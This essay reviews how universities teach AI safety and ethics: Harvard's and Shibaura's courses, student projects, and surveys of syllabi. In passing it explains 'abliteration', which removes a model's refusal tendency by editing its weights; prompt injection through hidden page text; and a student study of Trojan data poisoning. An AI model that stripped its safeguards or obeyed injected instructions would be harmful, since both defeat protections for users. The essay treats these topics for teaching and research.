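| Existential or alignment | The AI system itself | An AGI pursues the wrong goals | Years to decades |
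| Operational | The AI system, unintentionally | A driverless car hits a pedestrian | Now |
| Misuse | A person using AI as a tool | Deepfake fraud | Now |
| Societal | Widespread use of AI | Mass job losses | Over several years |

Sorting risks by cause is easier to use than the NPTEL division into imminent and long-term risks because different causes suggest different responses. A company can close a fraudster's account, for example, but that does nothing about job losses. Stamos tells students that the course is mostly about misuse and presents the other three kinds of risk as context. He also argues that people in trust and safety have decades of experience with problems that AI safety researchers are only now discovering.

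The specialization allows for detailed examples, such as "abliteration", which removes a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and find that much of the difference lies in a single direction. They then change the model's weights so that its activity can no longer move in that direction. If the activity were just two numbers, the first representing refusal and the second everything else, the change would turn (2, 3) into (0, 3). The method takes minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

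Abliteration matters for all three subjects because it exposes a weakness in a safeguard, makes present harms such as fraud easier, and could help someone misuse a much more dangerous model. Stamos counted more than 5,200 models tagged "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. He uses them to explain why releasing a model's weights is hard to reverse. A company can repair a model on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded.

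The lecture is less precise about parts of the field other than misuse. Stamos compares ten lists of AI risks and marks Hendrycks's list as having nothing on operational problems, but one of its four sources of catastrophe is accidents within organizations.

Fairness has no clear place in the scheme either. Stamos includes fairness researchers among the four communities that work on AI safety, but none of his four kinds of problem is about discrimination. The parole software seems to be an operational problem, since the program made the errors and nobody intended them. Yet when he compares the lists of risks, he classifies fairness, which is in the US government's framework, as a societal problem. The software could be both, because one wrong score harms one defendant, while thousands of them can change how courts treat a whole population. A class on fairness would need to examine both kinds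 of harm, and a single lecture that also covers how companies train their models and how governments regulate them leaves little time for that.

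## 2024 to 2026: a research seminar at Harvard and a discussion course in Tokyo

Few university teachers who combined these subjects have published what their students thought. Two teachers who did so ran their courses in nearly opposite ways. At Harvard, students had to reproduce a research result to join Boaz Barak's AI safety course, and they spent much of the term on experiments. At Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, students wrote no code and spent about 40 percent of each class discussing problems or presenting to one another.

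### Getting into the Harvard course

Barak is a computer scientist who works part-time on alignment at OpenAI. He wrote one of the endorsements in Hendrycks's textbook, but when he first taught CS 2881R in autumn 2025, he mostly assigned recent research papers and reports. His announcement, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), ended with an assignment called Homework Zero, which applicants had to submit a month before classes began.

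Applicants had to replicate a version of "emergent misalignment". In the original experiment, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Barak offered each applicant up to $40 for computing costs. The assignment was a sensible entrance test because it measured the skill students would need most, and it let even rejected applicants see an important result for themselves.

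Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reported in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled out an interest form and about 70 took the course. The staff considered each applicant's homework, interest and background. About half the class were experienced undergraduates, and most of the graduate students were not PhD students. Some students already cared about the subject. Jay, Natalia and Atticus wrote up the opening lecture in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, and one of them helped run Harvard's AI safety student group.

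### What the lectures covered

In *Call for suggestions*, Barak asked for advice and hoped to cover many ways AI could go wrong, including misuse, surveillance, bias, arms races and loss of control. The course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), lists 13 weekly sessions of almost three hours each. The table below sorts the sessions by subject.

| Subject | Sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and present harms | Content policies; economic impacts; emotional reliance and persuasion; half of military and surveillance uses | 3½ |
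| Robustness | Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection and security | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk | Recursive self-improvement; capabilities versus safety; scheming, reward hacking and deception; half of military and surveillance uses | 3½ |
| Other | Introduction; how developers train language models; model specifications; interpretability; possible futures | 5 |

Catastrophic risk took up about 27 percent of the sessions, more than twice its share of Stanford's CS120. One session was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Another covered scheming, in which a model hides its real goals from the people training it. The session "Capabilities versus safety" also counts toward the total because Barak moved his material on catastrophic risks there after an earlier class ran over.

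Ethics got the same amount of time, but no session was devoted to fairness, privacy or bias, although Barak's early plan included bias. The class on model specifications, which are documents where developers set out how their models should behave, could also count as ethics. Students wrote their own specifications in class.

Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, both of Anthropic, were the guests at the one session on robustness, which covered topics from jailbreaks to preventing the theft of a model's weights. The outline compares attacks on language models with older attacks on software, such as SQL injection. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type a command instead of a name and make the database run it. Prompt injection works similarly. A language model reads its user's instructions and the web page it is summarizing as one stream of text, so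 it may obey an instruction that someone has hidden in the page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but this is much harder in a language model.

### Experiments, replications and projects

Students read and commented on papers online before each class. In most weeks, about four of them also gave a 15-minute presentation on an experiment they had run. One experiment planned for the second week tested whether a model performs better when told that it is a particular person. A program would keep a number, P, for each of 10,000 notable people and choose person i with probability

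e^(Pᵢ) / (e^(P₁) + e^(P₂) + … + e^(P₁₀₀₀₀))

The program would put "You are" and a person's name before some test questions, then raise that person's number if the model did well. With three people, numbers of 1, 0 and 0 would give the first person a 58 percent chance of being chosen and each of the others 21 percent. Names that helped would come up more often as the program ran. Developers use the same principle when they train models with rewards, which was the subject of that week's lecture.

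During the term, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that the experiments were working well as part of the course even when they failed, because researchers rarely hear about one another's failed attempts. The presentations were optional and earned no credit. Rinberg recommends offering credit and more guidance for them in future.

For the midterm assignment, groups recreated a result from one of five papers and then changed something, such as the model or the wording of the prompts. A headline figure is hard to reproduce but easy to grade, and the change required students to do more than run an AI coding tool on the original program. Rinberg thought the assignment was hard enough at the time but might not remain so. AI models can now complete much longer programming tasks, so a teacher copying the assignment would need to ask for a much more ambitious change.

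The final project was a paper of five to ten pages and a poster. Rinberg counted about 23 projects, of which Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists 19. Several tested published claims:

- **Introspection.** Anthropic researchers had found that models can sometimes detect a concept that someone has inserted into their internal activity. A student project reproduced this in a smaller model, which succeeded 20 percent of the time, but small changes to the prompt upset the result. The model was better at judging how strong the inserted concept was, with up to 70 percent accuracy.
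- **Trojans.** Another project trained 175 copies of a model with different amounts of tampered data. The hidden behavior appeared half the time when about 3.6 percent of the data was bad. Near that level, the same data produced a Trojan in some copies but not in others.
- **Delusions.** A third tested how four leading models respond to users with delusional beliefs. The best of three remedies reduced how often the models confirmed the delusions by 47 percent.

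Most of the other projects were about models' inner workings or whether their stated reasoning can be trusted. Besides the project on delusions, two dealt directly with present harms, one with invented cases in legal complaints and the other with misinformation. Another examined the moral choices models make. None tested whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others, so the students' research left much the same gap as the lectures.

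### What the Harvard students thought

The official evaluation from Harvard (2025) drew 44 responses from 65 students, but many people skipped questions.

| Question | Replies | Mean out of 5 | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Readings and other materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
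| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |

Of the 35 students who rated the course overall, 23 called it excellent and one rated it below "good". Students especially liked the guest speakers and the projects. They worked an average of about five and a half hours a week outside class, which is light for a graduate course, and several asked for more assignments or more technical lectures.

The most common complaint was about organization. When the term began, Barak had not decided what the assignments would be. Students started their final projects in early November and had to submit their papers on December 3. One student had not set aside time for another team project, because the syllabus did not mention the projects at the start of the term. Students also had to follow the course across Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a personal website. Rinberg agrees that the projects should start earlier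 and that students should see the grading criteria sooner. A second run of the course could easily fix most of these problems.

A student made the more serious criticism that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted the whole class to debate contested claims and question the guest speakers' research, and thought that putting almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. As an example, a commenter who was probably the same student wrote that Barak often mentioned critics of AI's effect on the climate, with whom he partly disagreed, but never held a class discussion about it.

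Of the 29 students who answered a question about controversial topics, 27 said they felt comfortable expressing their views. But a student can feel comfortable speaking and still have too little time to challenge a speaker, and this part of the complaint seems to have had wider support. The 21 replies to Rinberg's own questionnaire also showed a fairly strong wish for more time to do this, although Rinberg used ChatGPT to summarize them and doesn't say how many students wanted it.

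The ratings show that students valued the course, but the projects are better evidence of what they could do by the end. The projects don't show how much the students improved, though, because Homework Zero had selected people who could already replicate a paper. The staff could learn more by setting an individual replication of similar difficulty at the end of the term and comparing the scores.

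### The course's closeness to OpenAI

Barak disclosed his job at OpenAI on the course page and invited students to contact him or the university if it bothered them. He wrote that he would count it as a success if graduates went to work on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. He admitted in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and that he knew its methods best.

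Of the ten guest speakers named on the course page, four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic, one at Google DeepMind, and two at the safety research groups Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Students heard from several of OpenAI's rivals, but eight speakers worked for companies that build the models. This gives some support to the student who thought the course was too close to the industry's view.

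A commenter on Rinberg's post worried that courses taught by people close to OpenAI might focus on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies and ignore the danger of AI capable of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a plan to develop and deploy such AI, which the commenter considered extremely dangerous.

Another commenter replied that working for a leading AI company need not be a problem if the teacher tells students that many reasonable people consider the companies' behavior irresponsible. The commenter had some trust that Barak had done so, and was more concerned that computer science departments rarely hire people who are very worried about AI, so those people don't get to teach such courses.

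Barak gave recursive self-improvement a whole session. Judging by their titles, most of the readings were about whether it will happen and how fast, rather than whether a company should attempt it at all. That last question would have suited the kind of debate some students wanted.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, responded to the post by inviting faculty and graduate students at other research universities to run the seminar, and said the organization might help with administrative costs. Computing is unlikely to be the main expense. Barak reimbursed groups up to about $50 for the midterm and $500 for the final project, and most spent much less. Staff time would be harder to replace, because the course had four teaching assistants and Rinberg worked long hours. He thought a similar course could work without famous speakers.

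### A course without coding

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a course that needs much less. In 2024, 35 students took the seven-week elective at Shibaura, a private science and engineering university. Most places were for master's and doctoral students, but exchange students, including undergraduates, could also join. Because the students' backgrounds varied so much, the teachers left out programming and concentrated on teaching them to recognize failures, plan tests and argue for remedies.

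| Week | Main content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic machine learning |
| 2 | Neural networks and generative models; first group discussion |
| 3 | Guest talk on how to build a transformer, the design behind most language models; overview of alignment |
| 4 | Midterm presentations; guest talk on corrigibility, which means a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down |
| 5 | Outer and inner alignment; second group discussion |
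| 6 | Testing, governance and AGI; guest talk on the safety of AI agents |
| 7 | Final presentations and reports |

Outer alignment means that the goal developers give a system is the one they want. The boat that won points by crashing is an outer alignment failure. Inner alignment means that the system has learned the goal it was given. The mouse that ran to the wrong corner had not learned its goal.

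Each class lasted three and a half hours. The standard plan was 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks, an hour of work in fixed groups of five or six, and half an hour in which the groups presented their ideas and questioned one another. The remaining time was for a break and short discussions at the start and end.

Attendance counted for 20 percent of the grade, the midterm presentation for 30 percent, and the final presentation and report for 50 percent. For the midterm, each team chose a failure, such as a model stating falsehoods confidently, and proposed a test for it and one or two remedies. The final project was a longer plan that also covered who might be harmed and what would count as success.

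The main weakness of this design is that students planned tests but did not have to run them. Suppose a team plans to check whether a shop's chatbot reveals customers' addresses by asking it for them directly. The chatbot might refuse every direct request but still reveal an address when an email it is reading contains a hidden instruction. The team might never discover this unless it ran the test and then tried other attacks.

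The course was also mostly about alignment. Its learning objectives mention privacy and attacks such as prompt injection, but no week is mainly about ethics or robustness, so it does not clearly qualify as a joint course. Tan and colleagues describe AI safety education as distinct from AI ethics. They reproduce results from a 2021 survey by Ghotbi and Ho to show that Japanese students worry about AI. In that survey, 58 percent named unemployment as their moral concern, but the course's weekly plan has no session on work.

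### What the Tokyo survey can show

Nineteen of the 35 students answered a voluntary survey at the end. It asked how far they had achieved three things.

| Learning goal | Sufficiently | Somewhat | Neutral | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics of machine learning | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Range of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning about ethics and safety | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

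On each question, 16 students (84 percent) chose "somewhat" or "sufficiently", and two (10.5 percent) chose "not at all". Sixteen also said they were satisfied with the course. Because these totals are so similar, the same students may have given much the same answer to every question. If so, the survey may have measured how much they liked the course more than three separate kinds of learning. Checking this would require the students' individual answers.

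The survey can't support Tan and colleagues' suggestion that mixing technical lectures with group analysis helped students learn to reason about failures. Suppose one student's test score would have risen from 70 to 72 out of 100 over the course, and another's from 20 to 60. The first might report having achieved the goal "sufficiently" and the second only "somewhat", although the second gained 20 times as many points. Testing students before and after the course would show how much each had improved.

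Like the ML Safety Scholars survey, this one had no comparison group, so even a large improvement might have come from other courses or from students' own use of AI tools. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show what caused any gains and may overrepresent satisfied students. They plan to add tests before and after the course and to grade reports against set criteria.

So many people want to take Harvard's course that Barak could create a comparison group. He could choose by lottery among applicants who did about equally well on Homework Zero, and later give the same test to those who got in and those who didn't.

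The written comments from Tokyo are more useful for improving the course than for measuring it. Some students wanted coding or practical demonstrations, and others wanted fewer guest talks and more discussion. In response, Tan and colleagues planned to add short introductory videos and demonstrations of five to eight minutes, and to invite fewer guests. Students at Harvard also asked for more technical work and more discussion, even though their course already had plenty of experiments.

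One of the seven Tokyo teams turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. So a course without coding can lead to research, at least for students who do more than it requires.

### Nine courses compared

Tan and colleagues compare nine other courses before describing their own. Their main criterion is whether students get structured practice in technical safety work, such as attacking a model or checking it for bias.

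| Course or program | Main focus | Technical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Technical safety | Yes |
| Princeton COS597Q | Technical alignment | Limited |
| UC Berkeley's student-led course | Introduction with small projects | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783 | Trustworthy machine learning | Yes |
| MIT's ethics courses for engineers | Ethics and governance | Limited |
| BlueDot Impact | Alignment and governance | Partial |
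| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Ethics and social justice | Limited |
| University of Tsukuba, Human-Centered AI | Human-centered AI | Limited or varies |
| Tokyo and Kyoto workshops | Governance and philosophy | Limited |

They find that in the university courses outside Japan, students first learn what AI systems can do, then study safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and then practice evaluating systems. Carnegie Mellon's course, for example, covers unfamiliar data, privacy, tampered training data and jailbreaks, with assignments and projects. Berkeley's is easier for beginners and combines readings with two or three small projects.

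The pattern is useful for planning a technical course, but it has no separate place for ethics. MIT's courses, which use case discussions and essays, don't fit it well. The ratings are also inconsistent. Tan and colleagues write that every course outside Japan earned a "yes" or a partial "yes", but their table rates both Princeton and MIT "limited". They also describe Princeton students replicating or extending safety papers in code, which sounds like more than limited practice.

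In Japan, they find strong government interest in AI safety, including a national AI Safety Institute launched in 2024, but few courses that teach students to test systems. The University of Tokyo's course, for instance, covers AI in hiring, policing and health care through workshops and a paper of five to ten pages. The finding is plausible, but it rests on public descriptions and only three Japanese entries, one of them a series of events without academic credit. The Tokyo course appears to give far more attention to discrimination than Shibaura's. A student in Japan might need both courses to study present harms and alignment, much as students elsewhere needed separate courses before 2022.

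### Later runs and possible copies

Barak taught his course again in autumn 2026. Student notes on his blog (Barak, 2026) cover the first six lectures, through October 8, on topics including cyberattacks, training methods, recursive self-improvement, economics and reward hacking. Two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, spoke about the economy, which OpenAI's chief economist had covered the year before. The session on recursive self-improvement featured Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. Students therefore heard from at least one prominent critic of OpenAI, which partly reduces the concern about Barak's job. None of the six lectures was mainly about fairness or privacy.

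No account of a later run at Shibaura has been published, and no course elsewhere is known to have copied either course. The closest link is Mathematics for AI Safety, a 2026–27 graduate course from the Fields Academy in Toronto. Its page lists Barak's course under lecture notes from similar courses, next to courses at Toronto and Cornell, and lists Hendrycks's textbook as a suggested reading. But the course has its own plan, with weeks on mathematical guarantees of safety and on the theory of how agents make decisions.

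## What surveys of syllabi found, 2020 to 2026

The courses at Harvard and Shibaura show how two groups of teachers approached AI safety, but it would take a survey of many syllabi to show how many others teach ethics, robustness and catastrophic risk together. Researchers have published at least seven such surveys since 2020, but none set out to count joint courses. Most looked at ethics courses and sorted their contents into topics, so the results depend heavily on which topics the researchers chose. In a survey with no category for robustness, a course that spends a month on adversarial attacks looks the same as one that never mentions them.

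### Ethics courses in 2020

*What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) examined 202 courses on technology ethics in general and sorted their topics into 15 categories. AI and algorithms came fifth, behind law and policy, privacy and surveillance, philosophy, and inequality, justice and human rights. None of these five categories is specifically about reliability or catastrophe, though a class on either could have been counted under AI.

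In a second 2020 paper, *More Than “If Time Allows”*, the same researchers, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, read the syllabi or descriptions of 31 stand-alone AI ethics courses at 22 American universities and grouped the topics they found. Bias appeared in 87 percent of the courses, automation and robots in 71 percent, and privacy in 32 percent. A category called "Future of AI" appeared in 26 percent, or about eight courses.

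The category found in those eight courses included both superintelligence and the future of human jobs, so some of the eight may have covered only jobs. The existential threat of AI also came up under philosophy and morality, a category found in 14 courses. The number of courses that covered catastrophic risk could therefore be anywhere from a few to 22 of the 31. Robustness had no category, but Garrett and colleagues left out categories that appeared in fewer than five syllabi, so up to four courses could have taught it without affecting the results.

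Ethics was much rarer in technical courses. In an earlier review of nearly 200 courses on AI, machine learning and data science, only 12 percent of the technical ones mentioned any ethics topic. Garrett and colleagues looked at 20 technical courses that included ethics. Most left it until the last two classes, and one listed it for discussion only "if time allows".

### The exclusion critique

*You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021) examined who teaches AI ethics and whose work they assign. The researchers sampled 254 courses at 132 universities but could read the full syllabus for only 84. Computer science departments taught 83 of the courses, more than any other department. Interdisciplinary departments taught four, and only five courses made it practical for students from different majors to study together.

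The reading lists differed by department. Courses in the humanities and social sciences often assigned Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which are about present harms. Computer science courses often assigned Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Raji and colleagues don't say how many courses used each book, but the pattern suggests that a student's department affected which dangers of AI they read about. But ProPublica's "Machine Bias" was popular across the sample.

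Raji and colleagues call it "exclusionary pedagogy" when computer scientists teach ethics to other computer scientists without the people who study society professionally. They argue that harm from AI usually results from decisions by many people, including managers and salespeople, so making individual engineers more ethical won't prevent it. Their example is the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907. A royal commission blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper, but a later review of the organization found that confusing contracts were also at fault. They add that a short ethics module could make things worse if it convinces students that they can solve social problems alone.

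Introduction to ML Safety used the Boeing 737 MAX to make much the same point about organizations. But Hendrycks responds by teaching engineers ideas borrowed from other fields, while Raji and colleagues want people from those fields to help design and teach the courses. Most of the joint courses in this history follow Hendrycks's approach. For instance, all ten guests named on Barak's 2025 course page worked at AI companies or AI safety groups.

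The evidence does not fully support the argument. A syllabus shows which authors a teacher assigned, but not why. Raji and colleagues suggest that teachers look down on other disciplines, but teachers may simply assign what they know. The reading lists may also be less divided than Raji and colleagues believe, because they count Bostrom, who is best known as a philosopher, among authors with a background or position in computer science.

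### Letting software read the syllabi

In *Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, Javed, Nasir and colleagues analyzed 166 syllabi from 105 universities using topic modeling, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to appear together. People then name each group. Five groups were about course administration. The other five were about media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications.

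Nobody had to choose these topics in advance, which removes one source of bias. But the method is poor at finding rare subjects. If ten syllabi each had one class on superintelligence, the words about it would probably be too few to form a separate topic.

Javed and colleagues conclude that AI ethics teaching has separated into three "silos". Computer scientists learn to build systems, students on multidisciplinary courses learn to assess them, and students of law and the humanities learn to govern them. Their figures show a milder division. Computer science courses gave each of the five topics between 16 and 23 percent of their content. Humanities courses gave 31 percent to media and society, but about as much to philosophy and applications as computer science courses did. Law courses were the most specialized, with 45 percent on data security, but there were only five of them.

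Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score 24 American syllabi. They wrote 20 criteria, such as whether the course's goals were connected to fairness. The model scored each syllabus from 0 to 3 on every criterion four times, as an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator and an external evaluator. On some criteria, its scores were noticeably lower as chair than as instructor. The instructions therefore affected the scores, but since the same model played all four roles, this is little evidence of how real chairs and instructors would differ.

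The model was also bad at counting. When Andrews and colleagues asked it for general trends, its totals included more syllabi than they had given it. They wrote more specific instructions and checked its counts by hand, but at least one inconsistency seems to remain. They report that two of the six undergraduate courses focused on ethics, but also that 50 percent of undergraduate courses, or three, discussed it.

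Fairness was the most common theme, appearing in ten of the 18 graduate courses. Robustness appears only in a list of other themes, with no count of courses. That is weak evidence that these courses neglected it, because the model was instructed to look for themes such as equity, community engagement and social impact.

### Two surveys from 2026

*Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) came closest to measuring how much syllabi cover catastrophic risk. Hooper collected 24 AI ethics syllabi from 2023 to 2025 and sorted 285 topics into four categories. "Here and Now", which covers current uses of AI and their problems, had 127 topics. "Beyond the Horizon", which covers hypothetical futures such as AGI, had nine, or about 3 percent.

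Hooper counted each topic only once per syllabus, so the nine topics in that category came from at most nine of the 24 syllabi, or 38 percent. Garrett and colleagues found 26 percent for "Future of AI". The categories differ and both samples are small, so these figures can't show whether the subject has become more common. They could also leave out some teaching on catastrophic risk, since a class on using current AI models to design a virus, for example, might be counted under "Here and Now".

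In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) asked whether courses connect technical content with harms to society and with workplace skills, such as communication. They started with three courses in an AI degree program and added others from public lists, including one with 335 courses. They have confirmed 16 as relevant so far and analyzed six in depth.

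Zare and colleagues included only courses that dealt with effects on society, so all six covered harms such as bias, surveillance and job losses. Courses with detailed technical content explained clearly how a harm arises but paid less attention to governance, while courses with more social criticism often did not explain the technology behind the harm. Case studies and projects connected the technical and social material best when they required students to consider the system, its harms and the relevant skills in one assignment. This supports judging joint courses by their assignments as well as their timetables, though six courses are too few to establish a general rule.

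### What the surveys could detect

| Survey | Sample | Category for catastrophic risk | Category for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiesler and colleagues | 202 courses | Not among the five most common | Not among the five most common |
| Garrett and colleagues | 31 ethics and 20 technical courses | Partial: "Future of AI" and philosophy | No |
| Raji and colleagues | 254 courses, 84 with full syllabi | No count of topics | No count of topics |
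| Javed and colleagues | 166 syllabi | No | No |
| Andrews and colleagues | 24 syllabi | No | Minor theme, not counted |
| Hooper | 24 syllabi | Partial: AGI and other future scenarios | No |
| Zare and colleagues | 6 of 16 courses | No | No |

The samples probably missed most joint courses, so better categories alone would not have been enough. Hooper searched Google for phrases such as "AI ethics course", and Andrews and colleagues searched for syllabi on fairness and ethical computing. Neither search was likely to find Stanford's "Introduction to AI Safety" or Barak's course at Harvard. Hooper also excluded large open online courses, such as the NPTEL course, the largest joint course known.

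The samples also overlap, because all of the surveys in the table except those by Hooper and by Andrews and colleagues drew on Casey Fiesler's public list of technology ethics courses. The list supplied 123 of the 166 syllabi that Javed and colleagues used. Instructors contributed the courses themselves, and Garrett and colleagues warn that the list probably favors teachers who are active on social media. Any kind of course missing from the list could be missing from several surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

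No comparable survey of AI safety courses appears to exist. The nearest is the Shibaura teachers' comparison of nine courses, which was too small and selective to generalize from. The share of universities that teach all three subjects together is therefore unknown.

A much larger survey is now practical. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds*, the researcher Igor Chirikov used a language model to analyze 31,692 syllabi from one public university in Texas. He was studying rules on students' use of AI, but researchers could use the same method to look for classes on fairness, adversarial attacks and loss of control. The counting errors that Andrews and colleagues found are a good reason to check a sample by hand.

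### What degrees require

For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), Muzny, Ithier and colleagues searched the websites of 569 American universities and found 73 AI majors in April 2026, up from 62 in January. They could analyze the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors. More than a third of these majors and just under a quarter of these minors required a course on AI ethics.

Most students with an AI major can graduate without taking a separate ethics course, though they may study ethics within other courses. Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into 13 types, one of which was "Responsible/Ethical AI". None was for safety or robustness, so they would have had to count a required safety course as ethics, a technical subject or miscellaneous.

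The main guidelines for computer science degrees recommend little teaching on AI of any kind. A task force led by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, issues them about once a decade. According to Muzny and colleagues, the latest version, CS2023, recommends 12 of 270 core hours for AI. Those hours cover five units: fundamental issues, search, knowledge representation, machine learning, and "applications and societal impact". If the hours were divided equally, the last unit would get 2.4.

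None of the 12 AI units in the CS2023 guidelines, core or optional, has safety, robustness or catastrophic risk in its title, though a teacher could include these topics under societal impact or machine learning. The guidelines are only recommendations, and Muzny and colleagues found no university that had documented adopting them in full. Accreditation is more binding, and ABET, which accredits American computing programs, requires students to understand ethical, legal, security and social issues. But Garrett and colleagues note that universities decide how to teach them.

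### One course or many small units

Universities can teach these subjects in a separate course or spread them through courses that students already take. Barbara Grosz and colleagues describe the second approach, developed at Harvard, in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018). In one module of an AI course, students experimented with training methods relevant to self-driving cars, then wrote about an ethical problem with automated decisions in medicine, law or policing.

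Most of the evidence for this approach is about whether students like it. The pilot evaluation of the Harvard program asked students whether the ethics lecture was interesting and relevant. Skirpan, Beard and colleagues (2018) tried several ethics activities in a course on human-centered computing and surveyed students before and after. They found strong interest in ethics and did not have to sacrifice core material, which answers a common worry about class time. However, students' interest in ethics doesn't show whether they became more skilled at it.

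The University of Amsterdam set up a separate course after students on its AI master's degree asked for one. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes the course, a compulsory month of full-time study for about 150 students a year. Groups of three or four try to reproduce a published result on one of the four topics in the title. In 2021, a public competition for such work accepted 23 reports, nine of them from this course. Outside reviewers judged those reports, so they are better evidence of ability than a satisfaction survey. However, they cover only the best groups, and they show research skill more than ethical judgment.

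Lucic and colleagues say that spreading ethics through a whole degree is rare and hard to organize, partly because few computer science teachers have the right expertise. It is hard to say exactly how rare it is. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, surveyed 73 universities about their ethics teaching, but only 18 replied. The form had no option for ethics modules within computer science courses, so universities that offered them had to write them in under "Others".

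In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and proposed a course that covers bias, badly specified goals, failures in new conditions, misuse and weak oversight. They write that ethics teaching works best inside technical courses, but also that the field lacks strong evidence about which teaching methods work. One of the studies they cite in support, a survey by Javed and colleagues, analyzed syllabi and did not test students. Better comparisons will also need clearer definitions, since most of the 100 papers on the subject that Brown, Xie and colleagues reviewed in *Teaching Ethics in Computing* never explained what they meant by "ethics".

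Without such comparisons, the choice depends mostly on the material. Robustness is easy to add to a machine learning course, because students who have just trained an image classifier can attack it the same week. Fairness tests fit there too. Catastrophic risk is harder to divide up, because it involves technical failures, competition between companies and government policy, and no single technical course covers all of them. Time also matters, since ten courses with one 75-minute ethics class each would provide 12.5 hours, while Amsterdam's month of full-time study provides about 160.

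Small units also leave nobody responsible for connecting the subjects. A student might learn about reward models in one course and biased healthcare software in another without noticing that both can fail because of a poor stand-in for the real goal. The most promising arrangement is probably to teach the methods in existing courses and the connections in a separate one, ideally with a teacher from another department, as Raji and colleagues recommend. A university could test this by teaching every student the units, filling the separate course by lottery, and later giving everyone the same unfamiliar case to analyze.
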